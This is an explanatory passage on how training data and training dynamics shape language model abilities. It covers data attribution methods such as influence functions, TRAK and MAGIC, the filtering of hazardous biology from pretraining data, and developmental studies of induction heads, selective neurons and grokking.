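Models that behave alike may still differ internally. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues studied circuits for several simple language tasks in the Pythia models. They compared models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, using public checkpoints that covered 300 billion tokens of training. The abilities appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. The overall algorithm stayed much the same during training, even when different components took over parts of it.

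This is good evidence that the algorithms do not depend much on model size or on exactly when training stops. It is weaker evidence about seeds, because the Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott compared seeds and found that the components that matter most for interpreting ambiguous words were in different layers from seed to seed. In small models trained on modular addition, even the algorithm can differ.

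Biderman and colleagues conclude that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across training runs. If a different neuron performs the same function in each run, a description like "neuron 347 in layer 8" is too specific. A training explanation might correctly predict that a model will learn to match verbs to their subjects, and even which algorithm it will use, without predicting which neurons will implement it.

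Some of the variation comes from the researchers' tools. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same part of Llama 3 8B, and at one large autoencoder size only 30% of the features matched. The language model was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the autoencoders. Before researchers compare the insides of two models, they need to check that two analyses of the same model agree.

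### Claims about a recipe and claims about a run

Biderman and colleagues observe that anyone who studies a phenomenon across random seeds treats the details of each seed as noise. That makes sense when the question is about the training process, but those details may explain why one particular model has a capability.

Whether training explains why a model has a capability depends on which model it is compared with. Training on sums is a good explanation for why model 37 can add when a model trained without them cannot. It doesn't explain why model 37 can add when model 38, trained with the same recipe, cannot, because both models trained on sums. That explanation has to start from the random seed, which gave the two models different starting weights or a different data order.

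An engineer who wants to know whether the sums gave one particular model its ability has to rerun that model's seed without them. Suppose 90 of 100 seeds produce a model that can add when the data include sums, and 10 do when other text replaces the sums. These results support the claim that the recipe produces the ability in about 90% of runs and that the sums raise that share by 80 percentage points. They do not show whether model 37 owes its ability to the sums, because seed 37 might be one of the 10 that succeed without them.

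If seed 37 fails without the sums, the engineer can say that this run produced the ability because of the sums. A careful engineer would repeat the test with several kinds of replacement text, because new text changes every later update, and a single failure might be due to those changes rather than to the missing sums.

Even if seed 37 still succeeds, the sums may have mattered. The engineer may have removed the sums from web pages while textbooks in the data still contained enough to teach addition. This is the problem of the leaves and the strike, and removing either source alone would make both look irrelevant. Birch recommends a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which starts with the most plausible story in which the outcome does not happen and then lists what would have had to be different. For seed 37, that story is probably one in which neither the web pages nor the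 textbooks contain sums, and the engineer can test it by removing the sums from both.

The developers of a very large model often have only one full training run. If that model can add, they know that the recipe can produce the ability, but not how often it would. They may still be able to explain part of what happened in that run. If they saved a checkpoint from before the model could add, they can continue training from it twice, once with sums in the data and once without. If only the branch with sums learns to add, the sums made the difference from that point on. A run with another random seed might never have reached a checkpoint from which the same sums would work.

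## How can a capability be traced to particular training data?

To find out what a set of training examples contributed, an engineer can rerun training without the set. Averaging over several seeds gives its effect:

effect of the set = average over seeds of (score with the set − score without it)

Suppose models trained from three random seeds score 92%, 88% and 90% on addition when the training text includes written sums, and 31%, 25% and 34% when it doesn't. The differences are 61, 63 and 56 points, so the average effect is 60 points. Researchers call estimating such effects "data attribution", whether they use this direct test or a method that needs less computation.

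### Filtering out a body of knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They asked whether a model would lack certain knowledge about biology if its pretraining data left out the text that conveys it. The knowledge concerned research that people could misuse, and was a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

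The researchers trained the baseline model on all the data. For the filtered models, they drew up a list of technical terms and, in the strictest version, dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They used a little of the remaining text twice so that each filtered model, like the baseline, trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

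The researchers started from a four-option test on which always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and compared the probability the model assigned to each one. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on that version, and as well as the baseline on general tests unrelated to biology.

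O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models remained resistant to learning it through 10,000 steps. By contrast, when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining, further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression. This is good evidence that suppression had left the knowledge in the weights, whereas filtering had kept most of it from forming.

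The filtered models lacked the facts to answer the questions from memory, but they could still answer them when the prompt included a biology text containing the answer.

The experiment compares only a few models, because they are very expensive, so its results are not averaged over many seeds. But a fall to chance on about a thousand questions is probably too large for differences between seeds to explain. It is harder to say which documents were responsible, because the filter was deliberately broad and removed a lot of harmless biology. The result therefore applies to the whole 8.42% it removed.

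O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting their scores to fall further. The scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions. If so, documents can raise a score without teaching any of the facts that the test is meant to measure.

Newer methods filter individual tokens and leave the rest of the document in place. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rathi and Radford in which token filtering became more effective as models grew, but consider it an open question whether filtering stays effective and affordable for the largest models.

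### The cost of testing single examples

The direct test becomes impractical for single documents. *LoRIF* (2026) includes one of the more thorough attempts, with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and 1,024 passages of training text. The researchers chose 50 passages at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the text and 50 models that each lacked one of those passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 passages the same way would take 51,250 runs. Modern language models are trained on at least hundreds of millions of documents.

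### Influence functions

Statisticians can estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They calculate how the trained model would change if that example counted very slightly more or less, then scale that change up to a full removal.

Write θ for the model's weights, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one example z, and L(θ) for the average loss over all n examples. Suppose that training has reached the weights θ\* where L is lowest, so its gradient there is zero. Now let z count slightly more, by adding ε × ℓ(z, θ) to the average loss, where ε is a tiny number. The lowest point moves to new weights θ_ε, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

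∇L(θ_ε) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0

Close to θ\*, the gradient of L grows in proportion to the distance from θ\*. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, describes how fast it grows in each direction, so ∇L(θ_ε) is roughly H(θ_ε − θ\*). Putting this into the equation and solving gives

θ_ε − θ\* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*)

Each example already counts for 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

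change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*)

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss on the training example z is to small changes in the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how steeply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If that loss rises steeply in some direction, removing z moves the weights only a little that way.

The mean of 1, 2 and 6 is small enough to check. Let the model be a single number θ, with the loss (θ − x)²/2 for each data point x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 3. The gradient for the point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will shift the mean by

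(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1

In fact, the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The prediction is too small because the formula assumes that all three points still determine θ, when only two remain. With a million points, removing one would give an error of about one part in a million. Removing a large share of the data makes the error serious again. If half the points are removed, the formula predicts only half of the true shift in the mean.

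To get from weights to behaviour, one more gradient is needed, that of the loss on a test question:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × (gradient of test loss) · H⁻¹ (gradient of z's loss)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on that question, so z was helping.

### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian has an inverse, but neither is usually true of a neural network. The Hessian is also far too big to store. For GPT-J, it would have about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, the square of the number of weights.

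Barez and colleagues describe how researchers have worked around both problems. For the first, researchers estimate a different quantity, the weights that best allow for a small change in z's importance while staying close to the network's present weights and outputs. This quantity is well defined even if training stopped early, but it isn't the same as the result of training again from scratch. To save space, a method called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the table with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means storing about 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

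TracIn, another method, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. A single update on z changes the loss on a test question by roughly

−learning rate × (gradient of test loss) · (gradient of z's loss)

When the loss gradients for training example z and for the question point the same way, training on z also helps the model with the question. TracIn adds up the dot products of these gradients over several checkpoints. This takes little compute, but it can miss what happened between checkpoints.

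### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the opposite approach and retrained a network 300,000 times, each time on a random half of the training images in CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They recorded how strongly each network favoured the right category for each test photograph. Training one network took about 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so training them all one after another would take roughly two months.

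They then fitted a simple equation for each test photograph:

predicted result = constant + sum of the coefficients of the training images included

Each training image's coefficient estimates how much including that image helps or hurts. On new random subsets of the training images, the equations' predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average results of training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the equations by removing training images chosen to cause errors. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make networks give the wrong answer.

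Adding up coefficients works surprisingly well, given how much the effect of one image might depend on the others. But a random half of a large collection always contains a fairly typical mixture, so the high correlation is weaker evidence about what happens when somebody removes every picture of a certain kind.

Few researchers can train 300,000 models, and nobody can train that many large language models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gets similar information from a handful of models. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, which allows it to use a known formula for how removing a training example affects a simpler statistical model. It also compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and averages the estimated effects over several trained networks.

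To judge such methods, Park and colleagues train models on random subsets of the data and compare the actual results with the method's predictions. They score the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

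### The average run and the actual run

Datamodels and TRAK estimate an example's average effect across training runs with different random seeds. Someone with a finished model may instead want to know how the example affected that particular model. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse these two questions. They add that examples seen later in training tend to have more influence.

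To see why the order matters, suppose a model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each of the same three numbers in turn.

| Order | Final value | Final value without 6 | Effect of removing 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | 1.25 | −2.375 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 2.625 | 1.25 | −1.375 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The average effect over all six possible orders is −1.5. That is the right answer for someone about to train a new model in a random order, but it is wrong for a model trained on 6 last, where that number had a much larger effect, and for one trained on 6 first, where it had a smaller effect. Real networks are more complicated. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that an example could even help at one stage of a small network's training and hurt at another.

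Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the difference in an equation. If a method predicts a model's result from its training data, then

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result between seeds

A better method can reduce the error in predicting the average loss across seeds, but not the variation between seeds, because runs on the same data with different seeds still give different results. If a model's loss on a question typically differs from that average by 0.5, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically be off by 0.5 for a particular model.

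Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing every random choice, so that the finished model depends only on the weight given to each training example. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the model's answer.

They tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the data and retraining with the same random choices. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than guessing.

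| Method | Question | Cost | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Average run | 300,000 small networks for CIFAR-10 | Correlation above 0.99 with average results |
| TRAK | Average run | A handful of trained networks | Can match datamodels for 100–1,000 times less computation |
| MAGIC | Actual run | Three to five training runs for each test question | Rank correlation of 0.96–0.97 when 1% of the data is removed |

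The figures in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, TRAK's low score in the MAGIC experiments comes from a test of predictions about particular models, which TRAK was not designed to make.

MAGIC takes little compute to explain one answer, but the amount grows with the number of answers. Explaining a model's answers to 1,000 sums would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas the compute TRAK needs would hardly change. MAGIC also requires a training process in which small changes to the data have smoothly varying effects. Engineers can often arrange this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

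Even an exact calculation of influence has the same problem as the example with the mean of 1, 2 and 6. MAGIC calculates the effect of a tiny change exactly and assumes that the effect of a large change is proportionally larger. For the three numbers, it would also predict −1. Consistent with this, Ilyas and Engstrom found that their predictions got worse as they removed more of the data, up to 20% of it.

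A perfect answer about individual runs would also answer the question about the average, since an engineer could repeat the calculation for many seeds and average the results. But the engineer couldn't recover the result for any one seed from the average alone.

Neither answer shows an engineer what to include in future training. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that text that helped a model acquire an ability may add little once the model has it, and that text with no effect early on may become useful later. For example, a model could have needed a primer on addition to learn to add, but would gain nothing from another copy now.

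### Facts and reasoning

Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match a model's output word for word. It finds text that the model has repeated, so it works well for a sentence about where Celine Dion was born. It is much less useful for a translation, which may combine what the model learned from thousands of texts without copying any of them.

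Influence functions can find connections that don't involve shared wording. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the most influential training documents is about a pop singer, but it follows each English sentence with a rough Chinese translation.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues, compares the training data that influences factual answers with the data that influences reasoning. The researchers used influence functions to rank documents from a 2.5-billion-token sample of pretraining text, for language models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set. For simple mathematical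 problems, the top documents seldom contained the answer, but a document that was influential for one problem tended to be influential for others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a procedure, for example with a formula or code.

This fits the idea that models solve such problems by applying methods they learned from many examples. But an influence score is an estimate, and Ruis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the top documents. The sample was also a small part of the pretraining text, so an answer missing from the sample may have been elsewhere in that text.

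Later work supports the contrast but complicates it. According to Matlin and colleagues, tracing studies have found that knowledge depends on something like memorisation and reasoning on something more like generalisation. They also report that the training examples with the most influence on a factual answer need not state the fact. Documents about other Polish scientists born in Warsaw, for example, might help a model say where Marie Curie was born, because they make "Warsaw" a likely answer. So if a tracing method ranks those documents above a biography of Curie, this shows neither that the model reasoned its way to the answer nor that the method failed.

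A ranking of training documents is hard to check when nobody knows which ones belong at the top. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes this point about open-ended text, where one sentence may get its facts from one source and its style from another. The most reliable check is to remove the top-ranked examples and train again. Another check, which takes less compute, is to give the finished model a single update on those examples and measure how much the probability of its original answer changes.

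Matlin and colleagues add that attribution works badly when a model performs close to chance, because there is hardly any ability to trace. They are also cautious about making a finished model unlearn material instead of training one without it. The model may recover the behaviour after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage knowledge related to that material.

### When documents duplicate each other

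Suppose documents A and B both state that a certain town has a clock museum, and a model trained on either one can answer a question about the museum. Removing only one document leaves the model able to answer, but a model trained on neither can't. This is the same problem as the leaves on the line and the drivers' strike, and it is common in large collections of text.

Datamodels do somewhat better here because they remove documents at random, so A is sometimes present without B. If each document is included half the time, the best-fitting equation is 25% plus 50 percentage points for each document present.

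| Documents in the training text | True accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 25% |
| A only | 100% | 75% |
| B only | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 125% |

The equation correctly gives credit to both documents, but it predicts an accuracy of 125%. No set of coefficients could fit all four rows, because A's effect depends on whether B is present. With 50 such documents, random halves would not help either, because every coefficient would be practically zero. A document makes a difference only when the other 49 are all missing, which happens in about one in 560 trillion random halves.

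Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used invented facts to measure how much duplication affects attribution. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns one fixed value. Since the functions appear nowhere else, the model could have learned the answers only from those documents. The researchers varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and checked whether attribution methods ranked the right documents at the top.

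TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, and less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the test questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. An ordinary keyword search, which doesn't use the model, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Part of the trouble comes from the standard loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, then

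gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When the model is 99% sure of a token, the standard gradient is only a hundredth as large as the other one. The words that state a fact can therefore get almost no credit precisely because the model has learned them well. Repetition probably makes this worse. Yu and colleagues also found that the relevant words make up a small part of each document, and that averaging over the whole document drowns them out. Using the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of right documents found by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

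Finding the documents that state a fact is different from predicting the effect of removing them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them would have no effect, so a score near zero for each would be correct, but a method that gave those scores would fail this benchmark. Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds change against retraining on another set of facts, where it improved the results of every method they tried, by up to 4.9 times.

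Adding up the scores of individual documents is a poor way to choose a group to remove. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others, who used EK-FAC to look for the sources of abusive language in a small model. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced abusive language by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many of the high-ranking documents were harmless apart from a few words. When the researchers instead penalised the model for learning roughly 2% of the tokens, chosen for their context as well as their scores, abusive language fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

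A general ability such as addition may have more redundant training data supporting it than any single fact does. The small transformer in *Assign and Add* learned modular addition from about 70% of the possible pairs, and it could also add pairs from the 30% or so that the researchers had kept out of its training. It didn't need those pairs to learn the task, and it could very likely have done without almost any other single pair, but it could not have learned with no pairs at all. Ranking the sums individually would not reveal this. An engineer could learn more by removing larger and larger shares of the sums, training models with several random seeds at each level, until the models stop learning to add.

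## What does observing a model during training reveal about what it has learned?

If a model can no longer add when engineers retrain it without the sums in its training text, they know that the sums mattered, but not what the sums changed inside the model. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can help show this. Researchers can test each checkpoint and look for the same internal structures in all of them to see when an ability appeared and what else changed around that time.

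Naomi Saphra thinks researchers should observe models during training far more often. In The Gradient, she calls the habit of explaining a finished network's structure without asking how it developed "interpretability creationism". She compares it to how Europeans long explained cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. They thought the nesting bird fed the cuckoo chick out of hospitality, and it is hard to see that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird without considering how cuckoos evolved. A structure in a network may similarly be a leftover that has lost its function, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had one. It may also have been a step towards something else, as sensitivity to light came before complex eyes. A researcher who looks only at the final checkpoint could mistake any of these for how the network does its job.

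### Selective neurons

Saphra's favourite example comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. Researchers measure this with an index:

selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activity for the class it responds to most, and r is its average activity for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

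Training experiments suggest that a network can learn to recognise cats without relying heavily on selective neurons, such as those that respond mainly to cats. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. This raised ResNet18's accuracy by over 2% on a collection of small photographs. In another network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. They preferred this method to switching off neurons in a finished network, which can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place.

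In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), dropped over the next few epochs, and then levelled off. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but applying the penalty only from epoch 5 made hardly any difference.

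In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that networks perform better if researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. That matches the result for ResNet18 but not for ResNet-50, where preventing them from the start of training hurt performance. The two studies used different networks and images, so both results can be right, but they don't support a general claim that selective neurons are bad for a network.

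In ResNet-50, selective neurons work rather like scaffolding. Removing it from a finished building does no damage, though the builders may have needed it. The neurons therefore belong in an explanation of how the network came to classify images, but they contribute little to an account of how it does so now. (The last layers are an exception, because selective neurons stay important there throughout training.)

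Nobody knows exactly how the scaffolding helps. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represent images in similar ways during the first few epochs. They suspect that the late layers use the early layers' crude class signals as a shortcut, but they have not shown why this shortcut leads to a better network later. The penalty may also disrupt early training in some other way, since networks can be more fragile then. Barez and colleagues report that poor data early in training can cause permanent damage that it would not cause later.

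Saphra accepts that causal claims about training require intervention as well as observation, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to arise in nature. She also accepts that some claims don't require studying training. For example, a researcher can establish that a neuron responds to cats by examining the finished network.

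### Induction heads

Interventions on a finished model can mislead too. Suppose a model stops producing French when a researcher switches off one neuron. The neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact with so many others that switching it off disrupts the model more generally. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that timing can help distinguish these cases, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability.

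The best-known case concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Suppose a text begins A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The repetition suggests that C comes next, and a transformer can predict this with two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer marks every position with the token that came just before it.

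| Position | Token | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | after A |
| 3 | C | after B |
| 4 | A | after C |
| 5 | B | after A |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 5, where the current token is B, it attends to an earlier position marked "after B". This is position 3, and the head copies the token there, which makes C a more likely prediction. The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works even for a surname that never appeared in the training data. It normally requires at least two layers, because the induction head uses marks that another head has already made.

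In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues tracked these heads across the training of many language models to learn whether the heads were responsible for in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. They measured this ability by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. A loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th gives a score of −0.4. A lower score means the model gains more from the extra text.

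According to Barez and colleagues, the earliest checkpoints relied on how common each token was, and seeing "A B" earlier in the text did not help them predict B after a later A. Induction heads then formed between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the in-context learning score improved sharply and the training loss curve had a small bump.

The two changes could still have been a coincidence or had a common cause. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to give each position information about the previous token automatically. An induction head could then work in a one-layer model. One-layer models gained an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and models with more layers improved earlier than usual.

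This is good difference-making evidence, because the researchers changed how easily the heads could form and the ability changed along with the heads. But the change to the model isn't a perfectly clean intervention in Woodward's sense, because every head in the altered model can use information about the previous token, and some of the improvement may come from other uses of that information.

### What later work changed

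In later small, controlled experiments, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that many heads gradually became better at induction and that their contributions mostly added together. The model's improvement looked sudden even though no single head changed suddenly. A researcher looking for one head that switched on at that moment might therefore find none, even though induction heads caused the improvement.

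In-context learning can also disappear during training. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had shown that transformers learn in context only if the training data have certain properties, such as rare items that appear in bursts. Singh and colleagues kept training models of this kind and found that the ability could fade while the training loss was still falling. The models came to rely on information stored in their weights instead of information in the context. A researcher who tested only the final checkpoint would not know that the models had once learned in context.

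In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact summary of a task. Suppose a model has to continue the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; fast". The answer, "slow", appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head has nothing to copy, but a function vector head can pass on something like "give the opposite". When a model learned tasks from a few examples in its prompt, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads, especially in larger models. However, checkpoints saved during training showed that many of the function vector heads had started out as induction heads.

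These results do not refute the 2022 study, partly because the tests differ. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the earlier part of a long text helps a model predict later tokens, whereas Yin and Steinhardt measured whether a model can pick up a task from examples. The formation of induction heads can also explain a sudden improvement early in training even if other heads account for most of the in-context learning in the finished model. Biderman and colleagues still regard induction heads as a success for the study of training, because researchers have tested their link to in-context learning at many stages and in many settings.

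### Delaying syntax

In 2024 Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues tested more directly whether a structure causes an ability to appear. They studied masked language models, which learn by predicting words hidden from a sentence. Partway through training, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", such a head links "are" to "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet".

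The links appeared during a sharp drop in the training loss. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at a grammar test where they have to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as the sentence above with "is" in place of "are". The links may have made this improvement possible, or something else may have caused both and affected the links sooner.

The researchers added a term to the loss that discouraged attention links between grammatically related words. This delayed the links, and Barez and colleagues report that it also delayed the grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues also found that briefly discouraging the links early in training produced a better final model, which suggests that the links compete with other useful structures.

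The experiment gives much better evidence than the order of events alone that these models need this kind of attention to develop grammatical ability on the usual schedule. It is less informative about how the model uses the links, because anything that stops "are" from drawing on "keys" removes information the model needs to choose between "is" and "are", whatever happens in the later layers. The rest of the mechanism could therefore still take many forms.

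### Grokking

A network can also learn something long before any test of its behaviour shows it. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) soon got all their training sums right but did little better than guessing on new ones. After many more training steps, accuracy on new sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The researchers called this delayed improvement "grokking".

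Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did its sums. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. For each number a, it used the values of cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle. The number w sets how far round the circle each step goes, and the network used several different values of w. It then combined the positions of the two numbers with standard trigonometric identities:

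cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of cos 0° = 1, the answer 3 gets cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side, gets −1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer can score 0.998, so the network needs several values of w and adds up their scores. A wrong answer that nearly ties with the right one for one value of w will do worse for another.

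Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They made two measurements:

- They removed everything except the signals at the important values of w and measured the loss. It began to fall long before accuracy on new sums improved, so the algorithm was already taking shape.
- They removed only those signals and measured the loss on the training sums. It rose over the same period, because the network was relying less on memorised answers.

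The network had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400 and had mostly built the trigonometric circuit by about epoch 9,400. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, as it lost its remaining memorised answers. Anyone who dated the learning by test accuracy would have been thousands of epochs late. An observer could make the same mistake with Tolman and Honzik's rats, whose performance also lagged behind their learning.

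Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation for the delay. These networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Memorising more training sums requires larger weights, while the general method needs weights of about the same size however many sums there are. The general method takes longer to learn, but it incurs a smaller penalty once there are enough sums, so it eventually replaces memorisation. If this is right, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set of sums. The researchers made this prediction before they tested and confirmed it, which supports their explanation more strongly than if they had fitted it to the result afterwards.

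### The same accuracy from another algorithm

Nanda's network used the Clock algorithm, but other small networks use the Pizza algorithm, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described in 2023. In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and doubles its angle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is at an angle of 210°, which doubles to 420°, again giving 2 o'clock.

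The Pizza method fails on a single circle when two numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can still get such sums right by using circles with other values of w, where the two numbers aren't opposite. Both methods can therefore reach almost perfect accuracy. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could determine which method it learned, and some networks used several methods at once.

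This limits what researchers can conclude from measurements like Nanda and colleagues'. The Clock and the Pizza both use sines and cosines, so signals at the important values of w could grow stronger in a network using either method. To tell them apart, a researcher can check whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. This happens only in the Pizza, because the midpoint between the numbers moves closer to the centre of the circle as they approach opposite sides.

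### How common are such jumps?

Some sudden improvements come only from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to produce ten digits and gets credit only if all are right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right only about 11% of the time. This rises to about 35% at 90% per digit, and to about 90% at 99% per digit. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden improvement on whole answers. Barez and colleagues agree that this explains some reported jumps but not all, since others also appear in smoother measures, such as the loss on individual examples.

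Jeffares and Van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that there is little evidence of grokking and several other famous puzzles in real applications, so explaining each one separately may be an inefficient way to make progress. They still think such cases are useful for testing and refining general theories of learning.

Grokking gave researchers a network they could understand completely and showed that internal change can come well before a change in behaviour. Studies of more realistic models offer some support for the second finding. The grammatical links Chen studied formed before the ability they supported, and Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge seemed to have stalled. But large language models train on far more data than grokking networks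 and repeat it much less, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that quantitative results from grokking carry over to them.

Nanda and colleagues knew which signals to measure because they had already worked out the finished algorithm. Someone trying to notice a new ability forming in a large model usually lacks that knowledge, so a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm would be much more useful.

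### Counting the directions that matter

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a candidate. It describes how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. Consider all the settings of the weights near a trained solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. The volume they fill shrinks as ε gets smaller:

volume ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is larger, the volume shrinks faster, so the solution's weights must be more exact.

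When the two-weight network that computes w₁a + w₂b trains on many different sums, only w₁ = w₂ = 1 fits them all, and the loss rises in every direction from there. The settings with a loss below ε fill a small ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. When the network trains only on 2 + 3, every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The settings with a loss below ε then form a strip along that line with a width proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the ellipse's area by 99% but the strip's by only 90%.

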